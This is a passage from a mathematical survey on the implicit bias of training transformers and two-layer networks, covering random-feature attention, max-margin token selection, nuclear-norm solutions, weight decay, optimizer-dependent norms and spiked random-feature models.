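A random fully connected layer that takes the whole sequence as one long vector has worse bounds. For two targets of degree $p$, the table gives the factor that replaces $B(f_*)$, up to powers of $p$. Here $\beta$ is a unit vector.

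| Target | Random-feature attention | Random fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| $(\beta \cdot x_0)^p$ | $4^p$ | $(T+2)^p$ |
| Average of $(x_0 \cdot x_i)^p$ | $(4d)^p$ | $((T+2)d)^p$ |

For 100 tokens and $p = 3$, the bounds on the number of examples differ by a factor of more than 15,000. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the fully connected layer needs that many examples. But in experiments with 16 tokens of dimension 16 and equal numbers of trained parameters, the fully connected layer could hardly learn two targets that attention learned well.

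Fu and colleagues also add the identity matrix to every random key-query matrix, because they saw a similar pattern in the trained language model BERT. For targets that weight tokens by a power of $x_0 \cdot x_i$, this removes the polynomial dependence on $d$ from the bound. In their experiments, a stronger version of this change helped on one such target but hurt on targets that ignored $x_0$. Adding a fixed low-rank matrix instead of the full-rank identity would also change only the kernel, as it does in a ReLU network.

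### Sensitivity to a single word

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) defines word sensitivity as the largest relative change in a layer's features when one token vector changes by at most its own norm. For a random fully connected layer, word sensitivity is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the context length. For one random softmax head, it stays above a positive constant as $T$ grows, provided $T$ is at most of order $d/\log^4 d$.

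The proof for attention uses a change to one token that gives it large scores from a constant fraction of the other tokens. Softmax then moves nearly all of those tokens' attention to the changed token. In simulations, a ReLU version was less sensitive, and its sensitivity seemed to fall as context length grew.

The difference affects what a trained model can learn. Suppose two sentences differ in one word and have opposite labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and a model's outputs on them differ by at most $\gamma < 2$. If the model uses a random fully connected layer and then trains on one sentence, its squared error on the other is at least $(2 - \gamma)^2$, minus a term of order $1/\sqrt T$. Bombari and Mondelli prove this both for fine-tuning on the new sentence and, under assumptions about the data, for retraining from scratch. In experiments on film reviews, random attention often had an error below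 this bound, but they do not prove that it succeeds.

Their theorem also doesn't establish whether the limiting kernel is equally sensitive. The change to the token depends on the random matrix of a single head, and one change cannot be tailored to infinitely many independent heads.

### Tests on transformers that learn features

Some predictions of kernel theory also hold outside the kernel regime. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) study a linear regression task. Each input lists pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = \beta \cdot x_i$ plus noise, followed by a new $x$ for which the model must predict $\beta \cdot x$. Training draws $\beta$ from a fixed pool, so the model can either memorize the pool or learn to estimate any $\beta$ from the listed pairs.

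For kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, Turnbull and Simon find that the useful eigenfunctions come in order of polynomial degree. The degree-one part predicts with the average $\beta$ of the pool. The main degree-three part is proportional to $\sum_i y_i\, x_i \cdot x$ when the pool's average is zero, and it approximates regression on the listed pairs. Higher degrees encode finer statistics of the pool and lead to memorization. The kernel model therefore predicts well for new values of $\beta$ at first and then gets worse, although its features never change.

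They then trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 values of $\beta$, all with the same mean and covariance. The theory predicts that when a pool is symmetric, memorization starts with its fourth-order statistics. Transformers trained on an ordinary random pool came close to the general solution and then began to memorize. Reducing the fourth-order statistics to 30% of their usual size delayed memorization, and removing them kept the transformer generalizing throughout training. This is good evidence that the order of learning carries over to transformers, but weaker evidence for the full kernel answer, because the kernels contain no attention and the experiment doesn't compare the transformer's function with the minimum-norm one.

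Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, show that approximating the kernel predictor of an infinite transformer takes on the order of $T^3$ steps, for a fixed number of examples and a fixed accuracy. So if such a transformer can extend a task to ever larger inputs with only logarithmically many new examples, some algorithm must solve most instances in roughly $T^3$ steps. Under an assumption about how fast finite networks approach the infinite limit, the bound falls to roughly $T^2$ and also covers infinite networks that learn features.

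In the experiments, finite transformers achieved this kind of extension for induction, sorting and, on average, string matching. They failed at shortest paths, minimum cuts and parsing a context-free grammar. The bound predicts the parsing failure, but it permits shortest paths and minimum cuts, so the transformers' bias must be narrower than the bound.

A more direct test is whether the tangent kernel stays constant during training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks it on ten training points through an 800-epoch run of a vision transformer. The kernel changed sharply in about the first 50 epochs and was nearly constant after about 200. Ten points from one run are a small sample, but the pattern conflicts with the theory's assumption that the kernel keeps its initial value. A kernel that settles later can still describe the rest of training as the smallest correction,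 measured in that kernel's norm, to the function the network computes when the kernel settles. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves a related stability result for fine-tuning wide pretrained transformers. But the early epochs have already fitted the kernel to the labels, so its norm can't be derived from the random initialization alone.

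## A single attention layer: margins, nuclear norms and token selection

With infinitely many heads, each key-query matrix barely moves. When a single head learns to classify sequences, however, its key-query matrix grows without bound, and the head eventually puts nearly all of its attention on one token per sequence. Most theorems on the implicit bias of attention concern this single-head case and give the direction in which the matrix grows. That direction depends on whether training adjusts the matrix itself or its key and query factors.

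### Why attention settles on one token

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, study a head with output

$$f(X, z) = v^\top X^\top\, \mathrm{softmax}(X W z).$$

The rows $x_t$ of $X$ are the tokens of a sequence and $z$ is a query vector. The key-query matrix is $W = KQ^\top$, with the keys on the left. The vector $v$ combines the value weights with a linear classifier and stays fixed, since training changes only the attention weights. Each sequence has a label $y = \pm 1$, and the loss decreases as $y f(X,z)$ grows.

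Let $\gamma_t = y\, v \cdot x_t$ be the *payoff* of token $t$. (Tarzanagh and colleagues call it the token's score, which is easy to confuse with an attention score.) Then $y f(X,z)$ is the attention-weighted average payoff, so it cannot exceed the payoff of the best token, and it approaches that value only as all the attention moves to that token. Softmax gives every token some weight when the attention scores are finite, so no finite $W$ minimizes the loss.

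The best token has the highest attention score in every training sequence if, after rescaling $W$,

$$(x_{i,\mathrm{opt}} - x_{it})^\top W z_i \ge 1 \quad \text{for every sequence } i \text{ and every other token } t.$$

Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that for almost every dataset, some $W$ satisfies these constraints, provided the token dimension $d$ is at least the number $n$ of sequences and at least one less than the number of tokens in each sequence.

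The gradient shows which such $W$ training favors. If all tokens in a sequence except the best have the same payoff, that sequence pushes $W$ in the direction

$$\sum_{t \ne \mathrm{opt}} s_t\,(x_{\mathrm{opt}} - x_t)\, z^\top ,$$

where $s_t$ is the attention on token $t$. Adding one of these terms to $W$ widens the gap between the best token's score and the score of token $t$. Once $W$ is large, $s_t$ falls exponentially with the size of that gap, so the narrowest gaps dominate the gradient. Training keeps widening them, and the most efficient direction for doing so is that of the shortest matrix that satisfies the constraints. This is a support vector machine, the standard method for separating two classes with the widest possible margin, except that it separates tokens within a sequence.

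### Two ways to train the same matrix

The cleanest theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues concerns the *regularization path*, the path that the minimizer of the training loss follows as a bound on the size of the weights grows. If the bound applies to $\|W\|_F$, the minimizer converges in direction to the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm that satisfies the constraints. If it applies to $\tfrac12(\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2)$, the product $KQ^\top$ converges in direction to the set of matrices with the smallest nuclear norm that satisfy the same constraints, because the nuclear norm of a product is the smallest value of that sum over all its factorizations. When $K$ and $Q$ have $m$ columns, the minimum is taken only over matrices of rank at most $m$.

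Both kinds of solution have rank at most $n$. The constraints depend on $W$ only through the vectors $Wz_i$, so projecting the rows of $W$ onto the span of the training queries changes no constraint and increases neither norm.

The regularization path consists of global minima, and gradient descent need not follow it. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove results about gradient descent only for training $W$ directly. If all tokens except the best one in each sequence have equal payoff, there are no finite stationary points, and $W$ grows without bound from any initialization. It converges in direction to the Frobenius solution if the first step from zero favors the best tokens and later steps favor them by a sufficient margin. For separate keys and queries, they report experiments in which gradient descent approached the nuclear-norm solution.

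*Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* supplies a proof for special cases. When $K$ and $Q$ are diagonal, each diagonal entry of $W$ is a product of two weights, as in a diagonal linear network, and it evolves as

$$\beta_j(t) = w_{0,j}^2 \sinh \nu_j(t).$$

Unlike in regression, the largest $\nu_j$ grow without bound here, so the initial scale $w_{0,j}$ does not affect the limit, even if it is large. The limit has the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which for a diagonal matrix is the nuclear norm. The proof assumes that $W$ starts at zero, that the initial loss is low enough, that the other tokens have equal payoffs, and that the direction of $W$ converges.

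The conditions are much stricter for general matrices. The best tokens of different sequences must be perpendicular, each query must be parallel to its sequence's best token, and the components of the remaining tokens in other directions must cancel in pairs. The singular vectors of $K$ and $Q$ must also line up with these directions at initialization. Training then never rotates the singular vectors, so the problem reduces to the diagonal case. Random $K$ and $Q$ don't line up this way. The theorem also requires $m \ge d$, which rules out heads as narrow as those of the original base transformer.

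Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal (2026), in *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?*, measure distances in function space to check whether the architecture alone could produce a preference for low rank. The nearest matrix of rank at most $r$ to a given matrix has rank exactly $r$, unless the given matrix already has lower rank. Similarly, they find that for generic targets, the closest function an attention head without softmax can compute usually has the full rank the head allows. The exceptions they identify lie on the boundary of the set of functions the head can compute.

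### One fit, many functions

A two-dimensional example shows how many different solutions can minimize the nuclear norm. Let $e_1 = (1,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1)$. The first training sequence contains the token $e_1$ and a blank token $(0,0)$, with query $e_1$ and label $+1$. The second contains $e_2$ and a blank token, with query $e_2$ and label $-1$. The fixed readout is $v = (1,-1)$, so $e_1$ and $e_2$ have payoff 1 in their own sequences and the blanks have payoff 0. The constraints are $W_{11} \ge 1$ and $W_{22} \ge 1$.

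The identity matrix is the unique Frobenius solution, since any nonzero off-diagonal entry would add to the norm. The nuclear norm is at least the trace, so it must be at least 2, and every matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & b \\ b & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \le b \le 1,$$

reaches 2. The identity ($b = 0$) and the all-ones matrix ($b = 1$) are therefore equally good nuclear-norm solutions. But they give the token $e_1$ different scores under the query $e_2$, a pair that never occurs in training: 0 and 1.

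This can reverse a classification. With query $e_2$ and tokens $e_1$ and $(0, \tfrac12)$, the identity matrix gives the tokens scores of 0 and $\tfrac12$. Scaling it up moves all the attention to the second token in the limit, and the output approaches $-\tfrac12$. The all-ones matrix gives scores of 1 and $\tfrac12$, so scaling it up moves the attention to $e_1$ instead, and the output approaches 1.

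Gradient flow on $K$ and $Q$ can be solved here almost completely. Let $k_i$ and $q_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $K$ and $Q$, so that $W_{ij} = k_i \cdot q_j$. The loss depends only on $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$, which gives

$$\frac{dk_i}{dt} = g_i\, q_i, \qquad \frac{dq_i}{dt} = g_i\, k_i,$$

where $g_i > 0$ is the rate at which the loss falls as $W_{ii}$ rises. The sum $k_i + q_i$ grows in proportion to itself and never turns, while the difference $k_i - q_i$ shrinks to zero. $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ both grow like $\log t$, so the direction of $W$ converges to the matrix above with

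$$b = \text{the cosine of the angle between } k_1(0) + q_1(0) \text{ and } k_2(0) + q_2(0).$$

Gradient flow reaches a nuclear-norm solution, and the random start determines which one. Shrinking the initial weights doesn't remove this dependence, because it leaves the angle between the rows unchanged. With independent Gaussian rows of 64 entries, $b$ has typical size $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. Even a small $b$ matters in the limit. Given the tokens $e_1$ and blank with query $e_2$, all the attention goes to $e_1$ if $b$ is positive and to the blank if $b$ is negative. A diagonal start makes the rows perpendicular, so $b = 0$ and the dependence disappears.

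The initial function doesn't determine the trained one either. If $Q$ starts at zero, all attention scores start at zero whatever $K$ is, so all such heads initially compute the same function. But after training, $b$ is the cosine of the angle between the two initial rows of $K$. A functional $R(f - f_0)$ with a unique minimum therefore cannot predict the result, much as in the single-neuron example.

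### The start can also choose the token

When the other tokens have different payoffs, gradient descent may not even select the best one. Consider a head with a single trainable attention weight $w$ and three tokens whose attention scores are $-w$, 0 and $w$. Their payoffs are 1, 0 and 0.5. The average payoff rises with $w$ exactly when

$$\tfrac12 e^{w} - 1 - e^{-w} > 0,$$

which means $w > \log(1 + \sqrt3) \approx 1.005$. If $w$ starts below this threshold, it falls forever and the head selects the token with payoff 1. If it starts above, $w$ rises forever and the head settles for 0.5. The best token then has so little attention that the contest is really between the other two. A standard Gaussian start lands above the threshold about 16% of the time.

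Tarzanagh and colleagues prove the general version. A choice of tokens is *locally optimal* if, under the max-margin solution for that choice, each chosen token has a higher payoff than the tokens closest to it in attention score. If $W$ starts large enough and close enough to the direction of the max-margin solution for a locally optimal choice, gradient descent converges to that direction. In their experiments with five sequences of five tokens, the share of runs that reached the globally best solution approached 100% as the token dimension grew.

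Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, give conditions that rule out the bad outcomes. All tokens in a sequence except the best one must have equal payoff, tokens must be nearly orthogonal across sequences, and $W$ must start small but can start in any direction. A large initial $W$ could saturate the softmax on the wrong token, where the gradient nearly vanishes. They train $W$ by normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its norm. After $t$ steps, the cosine between $W_t$ and the Frobenius max-margin solution is within order $t^{-3/4}$ of 1.

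Normalization makes $\|W_t\|$ grow in proportion to $t$, so the initial matrix's share of $W_t$ falls like $1/t$ instead of $1/\log t$. When Vasudeva and colleagues also train the readout, on Gaussian tokens and with step sizes that shrink over time, their bound on the error in the direction of $W$ is only of order $1/\log t$.

The match-and-copy theorem in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* extends the Frobenius result to squared loss. This is harder because finite weights can fit a regression problem perfectly, in which case the weights need not grow. For the exact matching task, the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussian tokens rules out such fits with high probability. The theorem assumes that the loss reaches zero, that the squared gradients have a finite sum, and that interactions between error terms vanish. It also fixes the values at their correct setting and builds in the head that looks one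 token back. In experiments outside the clearest cases, the cosine with the max-margin solution generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95 within the training budget, and it was unclear whether the cosine was still rising. The paper does not resolve the case of separate keys and queries.

### When the values train too

Up to this point the payoffs have mostly been constant. In a real head the values train along with the attention, so which token is best can itself depend on the random start. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* analyzes this in a stripped-down model, $V\,\mathrm{softmax}(a)$, with one trainable score $a_j$ and one trainable value vector per position. Let $u_j$ measure how far value vector $j$ points in the direction that the classifier rewards. With logistic loss, and up to a constant in the first equation, gradient flow gives

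$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = c(t)\, s_j, \qquad \frac{da_j}{dt} = c(t)\, s_j\,(u_j - \bar u),$$

where $s_j$ is the attention on position $j$, $\bar u$ is the attention-weighted average of the $u_j$, and $c(t) > 0$ shrinks as the loss falls. Positions with above-average values gain attention, and more attention makes their values improve faster.

If all scores start at zero, the ordering of the positions never changes, and all the attention eventually goes to the position with the largest initial $u_j$. The values can start at random and at any size, so the theorem covers a random initialization that does not vanish, but only for the values. Attention may concentrate slowly, since the upper bound on the other positions' attention relative to the top position's falls only like $1/\log t$. With squared loss, $c(t)$ decays so quickly that attention concentrates only partially.

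In that model the concentration need not change the predictor, but on real sequences it can. The paper trains classifiers on sequences in which any single token reveals the class, so every attention pattern can fit the training data. An adversary could easily flip the prediction of a one-layer, single-head softmax model by changing one token. The effect weakened with more heads and layers because different heads attended to different tokens.

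Joint training can also keep attention from saturating. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) train an attention matrix and a linear readout together from zero initialization, on a task equivalent to checking whether the first and last symbols of a binary string match. They prove that the attention matrix grows quickly at first, then hardly changes while the readout grows logarithmically and approaches a max-margin separator of the attention layer's outputs. Because a growing readout can lower the loss by itself, the max-margin problem for tokens doesn't describe the final attention pattern.

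A nonlinear readout, such as a small network after the attention layer, may require a mixture of several tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues propose that $W$ then has one part that grows in a max-margin direction and excludes the unwanted tokens, and a finite part that sets the proportions of the remaining tokens. They support this formula with experiments but do not prove it.

### Explicit weight decay

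A penalty $\tfrac\lambda2(\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2)$ leads to the nuclear norm under much weaker conditions. The global minima correspond because of the identity for products, and Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that the local minima correspond too, for any differentiable loss. Their proof also covers the path to the minimum. Gradient flow on the penalized loss satisfies

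$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(K^\top K - Q^\top Q\right) = -2\lambda \left(K^\top K - Q^\top Q\right).$$

The imbalance between random keys and queries, which gradient flow otherwise conserves, therefore shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the penalty on the factors equals a nuclear-norm penalty on the product long before training converges.

In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, the penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from every singular value of the fit and sets those below $\lambda$ to zero. At $\lambda = 0.4$, singular values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 become 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The same squared penalty on a single matrix divides all five by 1.4 and leaves the rank at five.

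Kobayashi and colleagues find that weight decay lowers the rank of attention products in practice and that this can hurt language models. Their models did better when attention had its own decay setting. The loss of rank depends heavily on the strength of the decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports near-full rank at the default setting and roughly half that rank in the key-query matrix at a decay of 1.0.

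However, weight decay does not select a particular $b$ in the two-dimensional example. It adds $-\lambda k_i$ and $-\lambda q_i$ to the two equations, so $k_i + q_i$ grows more slowly but keeps the same direction. For a small enough $\lambda$, training ends at a finite matrix proportional to the one above, with the same $b$. Matrices that differ only in $b$ have the same nuclear norm, so the penalty does not favor one over another.

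*Unraveling Attention via Convex Duality* (Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues, 2022) rewrites the training of attention layers as equivalent convex problems, which removes the problem of local minima. The penalty becomes a nuclear norm over blocks of a larger matrix, which favors low rank across both features and tokens and makes self-attention group similar tokens together. A convex problem with an explicit penalty is close in form to a function-space characterization, but it describes only the global optimum, and convexity alone does not prevent ties like the one between the identity and the all-ones matrix.

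### What a typical dataset determines

Two training sequences leave many entries of $W$ untested, and ties would probably be rarer if the data covered every direction. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such a case. The tokens are Gaussian, and the labels come from a target attention head with key-query matrix $S_0$. The trained head uses the same matrix for keys and queries, so their product is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and it minimizes a squared loss with weight decay. The token dimension $d$ goes to infinity with the number of sequences proportional to $d^2$. The paper's results on error and spectrum are supported by established methods from statistical physics and by simulations, but are not fully proved.

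In that limit, the learned matrix has the same eigenvalue distribution as

$$\eta\,\big[\,S_0 + \delta Z - \epsilon I\,\big]_+ .$$

Here $Z$ is a random symmetric Gaussian matrix and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ sets negative eigenvalues to zero. The number $\delta$ measures the noise from having finitely many examples, and weight decay determines the threshold $\epsilon$. Strong target directions appear as isolated large eigenvalues, and noise forms a continuous bulk below them. With more data, weaker directions emerge from the bulk one after another.

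The bulk here does not depend on the initial weights, because the formula describes the global minimum regardless of where training started. So when a trained key-query matrix looks like random noise plus a few spikes, the noise is not necessarily left over from $W_0$.

The formula also shows that limiting the rank changes neither the training error nor the test error if the head has enough columns for all the eigenvalues that exceed the threshold. For a target of low rank $p_0$, training the factors needs on the order of $d\,p_0$ sequences, while training the product directly with a Frobenius penalty needs on the order of $d^2$. At $d = 512$ and $p_0 = 4$, $d\,p_0$ is about 2,000 and $d^2$ is about 262,000. In simulations with 100-dimensional tokens, Adam reached errors close to the predicted ones despite the nonconvex loss.

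Without label noise and with vanishing weight decay, Boncoraglio and colleagues find a threshold number of training sequences beyond which the test error is exactly zero. For sequences of two tokens, their formula gives a threshold of at most $d^2/4$. Beyond the threshold, the data determine the function uniquely, at least on typical inputs. Below it, multiple functions fit the data, the nuclear norm determines which one is selected, and the theory gives the average error of that function.

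### Adam and Muon select other norms

Large language models rarely train with plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, and its simplest idealization, sign descent, moves every weight by the same amount. Muon instead acts on whole matrices and makes all the nonzero singular values of an update roughly equal.

For a linear fit $Wx = y$, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that sign descent finds the solution whose largest entry is smallest, while idealized Muon finds a solution with the smallest spectral norm (largest singular value). For the earlier example $x = (1,2)$, $y = 5$, with weights starting at zero, sign descent raises both weights equally and stops at $(\tfrac53, \tfrac53)$. Muon stops at $(1,2)$, as gradient descent does, because a matrix with one row has only one singular value. On the input $(2,-1)$, the sign descent solution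 outputs about 1.67 and the Muon solution outputs 0.

For classification, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves a bias toward wide margins in the corresponding norms, with decaying learning rates and, for Adam, without the small stability constant that the usual version adds to its denominators. Applied to the constraints $W_{11} \ge 1$ and $W_{22} \ge 1$, these norms rank the identity and the all-ones matrix differently:

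| Norm of $W$ | Identity | All-ones | Procedure with a bias toward this norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 1.41 | 2 | Gradient descent on $W$ |
| Nuclear | 2 | 2 | Gradient descent on $K$ and $Q$ |
| Spectral | 1 | 2 | Idealized Muon on $W$ |
| Largest entry | 1 | 1 | Idealized Adam on $W$ |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because the theorems cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, and softmax attention isn't homogeneous. Still, the spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value, so a bias toward small spectral norm gives no reason to expect low rank. Training the factors separately wouldn't change this. The product of two matrices with spectral norm at most $c$ has spectral norm at most $c^2$, and suitable factors reach this bound, so keeping the spectral norms of both factors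 small amounts to keeping that of $W$ small.

Practical versions of these optimizers may not keep these biases. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) shows that Muon with a fixed number of approximation steps and a positive stability constant selects the Frobenius max-margin solution in linear classification. As the gradient shrinks, the constant dominates and the updates approach ordinary gradient steps. Removing only the constant doesn't necessarily restore the spectral solution, and the result can be neither the spectral nor the Frobenius one. According to *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026), adaptive methods with a stability constant can also end up with the Euclidean bias in homogeneous models. Both results again concern infinite training. A run that stops while its gradients are still far larger than the constant could behave like the idealized optimizer throughout.

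### From the matrix to the function, and back to the start

In the narrow model with a fixed readout $v$, results about the matrix $W$ translate easily into results about the function. If two tokens have different values of $v \cdot x$, the output on them determines how the head divides its attention between them, and therefore the difference between their scores. Enough such pairs determine $W$. The Frobenius norm of $W$ is thus a functional of the function, and its definition does not depend on the labels. When direct training converges to the max-margin solution, we know a great deal about the trained function. This translation fails once the values are also trained or several heads contribute, because different weights can then give the same output.

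Even in the narrow model, a direction does not determine every output. Because each example changes $W$ by an outer product with its query, direct training from any start gives

$$W(t) = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^n a_i(t)\, z_i^\top .$$

With a random start and few training queries, the trained weight matrix is exactly a random matrix $W_0$ plus a low-rank change. The change has no effect on a query perpendicular to all the training queries, so the head's attention on that query depends only on $W_0$, however long we train. The max-margin solution would instead give all tokens equal attention. In the two-dimensional example, $W_{12}$ likewise keeps its initial value throughout training.

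The vectors $a_i(t)$ also depend on $W_0$, and a large $W_0$ can change which tokens they give more weight. None of the attention theorems above covers independent random keys and queries of ordinary size. Tarzanagh and colleagues' local theorem allows a large $W$ only near a solution, Vasudeva and colleagues' theorem requires a small one, and the gradient-flow theorem for separate factors requires their initial product to be zero. Among the 2026 results, the polarization theorem allows large random values but assumes that attention is equal at the start. The match-and-copy theorem has conditions on the whole training run instead of on $W_0$, so it can apply after a large random start, but it can't be used to predict from $W_0$ whether the run will succeed.

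## Two-layer networks whose weights are a random matrix plus a low-rank change

Some theorems about networks with one hidden layer cover random initializations of ordinary size, provided the inner weights are trained for a single gradient step. That step changes the initial weight matrix $W_0$ to approximately $W_0 + uv^\top$. The rank-one term lets the network learn nonlinear functions that the random part alone cannot learn from the same amount of data.

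### Why one gradient step has low rank

Consider a network with $d$ inputs and $N$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

The vectors $w_j$ are the rows of the inner weight matrix $W$. The output weights $a_j$ start at random values of size about $1/\sqrt N$, so $f$ is close to zero before training. On one example $(x, y)$, gradient descent on half the squared error moves $w_j$ in the direction

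$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,(y - f(x))\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\;x .$$

Every row of the gradient is a multiple of $x$, so the gradient is an outer product: a column vector with one entry per unit, times $x^\top$. The same holds for any weight matrix that multiplies an input vector. With $n$ examples, the gradient is an average of $n$ outer products, so its rank could be as high as $n$.

Most of these terms nearly add up to a single outer product. Write $\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)$ as its average value $\mu_1$ plus a fluctuation. Since $f$ starts near zero, the average part contributes

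$$\frac{\mu_1}{\sqrt N}\; a\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top},$$

which has rank one. The fluctuations differ from unit to unit and from example to example, so they don't build up in any one direction. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, prove that the largest singular value of the remainder is smaller than that of the gradient by a factor of order $\log^2 n/\sqrt n$. They assume standard Gaussian inputs, a smooth activation, and a *proportional limit* in which $n$, $d$ and $N$ grow at fixed ratios.

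After the step, the weights are therefore $W_0 + uv^\top + \Delta$, where $u$ points along the initial output weights, $v$ points along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, and $\Delta$ is the remainder. For Gaussian inputs, $v$ estimates the linear part of the target. If the target depends on $x$ only through one projection $\beta\cdot x$, $v$ points along $\beta$ plus sampling noise. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce et al., 2024) gives a formula for the angle between $v$ and $\beta$. When the label is the sign of $\beta\cdot x$, the cosine of this angle is 0.62 with as many examples as input dimensions, 0.93 with ten times as many, and 0.99 with a hundred times as many.

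### When the change stands out from the random part

A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix $W_0$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/1,000 has a Frobenius norm of about 32, because its million squared entries sum to about 1,000. The squares of its 1,000 singular values have the same sum, and the largest singular value is only about 2.

Now add $uv^\top$ with strength $\theta = \|u\|\|v\| = 3$, and let $v$ have length 1. The new matrix sends $v$ to $W_0v + u$. The vector $W_0v$ has length about 1 and is nearly perpendicular to $u$, so the sum has length about $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.16$. The new matrix must therefore have a singular value of at least 3.16, well outside the random range. For a square matrix, Ba and colleagues' exact formula for the outlier simplifies to

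$$\theta + \frac1\theta \quad\text{if } \theta > 1,$$

which gives 3.33. If $\theta$ is below 1, no singular value separates from the rest, and the largest stays at about 2. A low-rank part strong enough to produce an outlier is called a *spike*.

The outlier's singular vector is also only partly aligned with $u$. The squared cosine between them is $1 - 1/\theta^2$ when the strength $\theta$ is above 1, which gives 0.89 at strength 3 and 0.56 at strength 1.5, and it is 0 at strength 1 or below. A change of strength 0.9 would leave no outlier in the singular values of $W$, although subtracting $W_0$ would reveal the change.

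A spike can be small by other measures. The change of strength 3 raises the Frobenius norm by less than half a percent and alters a typical entry of size 0.032 by about 0.003. A change would need a strength of about 32 to match the Frobenius norm of $W_0$.

### What the rank-one term adds to the function

In the proportional limit, random features alone can learn only linear functions. A general quadratic function of $d$ inputs has about $d^2/2$ coefficients, far more than the number of examples or units. When computing training and test errors, we can treat a random feature $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ as $\mu_1 w_j\cdot x$ plus independent noise. Ba and colleagues show from earlier results that ridge regression cannot beat the best linear function of the inputs, whether it uses random features, the tangent kernel, or smooth kernels that depend only on the inner product or the distance between inputs.

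After the step, unit $j$ computes roughly $\sigma(w_j\cdot x + u_j\kappa)$, where $w_j$ is its initial weight vector and $\kappa = v\cdot x$ is the input's projection on the spike. All units share the same $\kappa$, while their random parts differ. Suppose first that the network is much wider than $d$, so that we can average over units. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the random parts $w_j\cdot x$ and $w_j\cdot x'$ have correlation $\rho = x\cdot x'/d$, which is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. To first order in $\rho$, the kernel for training the output weights is

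$$K(x,x') \approx \mathbb{E}_u\big[\,m_0(u\kappa)\,m_0(u\kappa') + \rho\, m_1(u\kappa)\,m_1(u\kappa')\,\big],$$

where $m_0(t) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(z+t)]$ and $m_1(t) = \mathbb{E}[z\,\sigma(z+t)]$ for a standard Gaussian $z$.

Without a spike, $u = 0$, and if the activation also has mean zero, $m_0(0)$ vanishes and only a multiple of $x\cdot x'/d$ remains, the kernel of a linear model. If the $u_j$ are of order one, the first term depends on the two inputs through nonlinear functions of $\kappa$. At $d = 1{,}000$, that term can be of order one while $\rho$ is only about 0.03.

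Cui and colleagues study the resulting *spiked random-feature model* in the proportional limit, with the inner weights fixed at a random matrix plus a rank-one term. They find that the model can learn nonlinear functions of $\kappa$ but, for any fixed $\kappa$, remains linear in the perpendicular directions. They derive its test error with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but the predictions closely match simulations of actual two-layer networks with 2,000 inputs.

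When the activation is the error function, averaging $\mathrm{erf}(z + u\kappa)$ over $z$ gives $\mathrm{erf}(u\kappa/\sqrt3)$, so the random part flattens the curve. At $u = \sqrt3$ the average is $\mathrm{erf}(\kappa)$, which can match a target $\mathrm{erf}(\beta\cdot x)$ if $v$ points along $\beta$. For this activation and target, Ba and colleagues prove that one large step followed by ridge regression reduces the test error to order $d/n$.

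For other targets, some error can remain no matter how much data is used. If all output weights start at the same value, every $u_j$ is equal, and the only functions of $\kappa$ available are combinations of $m_0(u\kappa)$ and $\kappa\, m_1(u\kappa)$. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) shows that more varied initial output weights make more functions available. With error-function units, a single initial value yields monotonic sigmoids, while two values allow curves that rise and fall. The distribution of the initial output weights affects the learned function even though retraining replaces those weights.

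All of these analyses use one batch of data for the step on the inner weights and a fresh batch for ridge regression on the output weights. For the second batch, the features are fixed. The trained function minimizes

$$\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_K^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty and $K$ is the kernel of the finite network. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, this becomes the fit with the smallest kernel norm whenever a perfect fit exists. So the functional $R$ is known before the second batch of labels, and the first batch affects it almost entirely through $v$.

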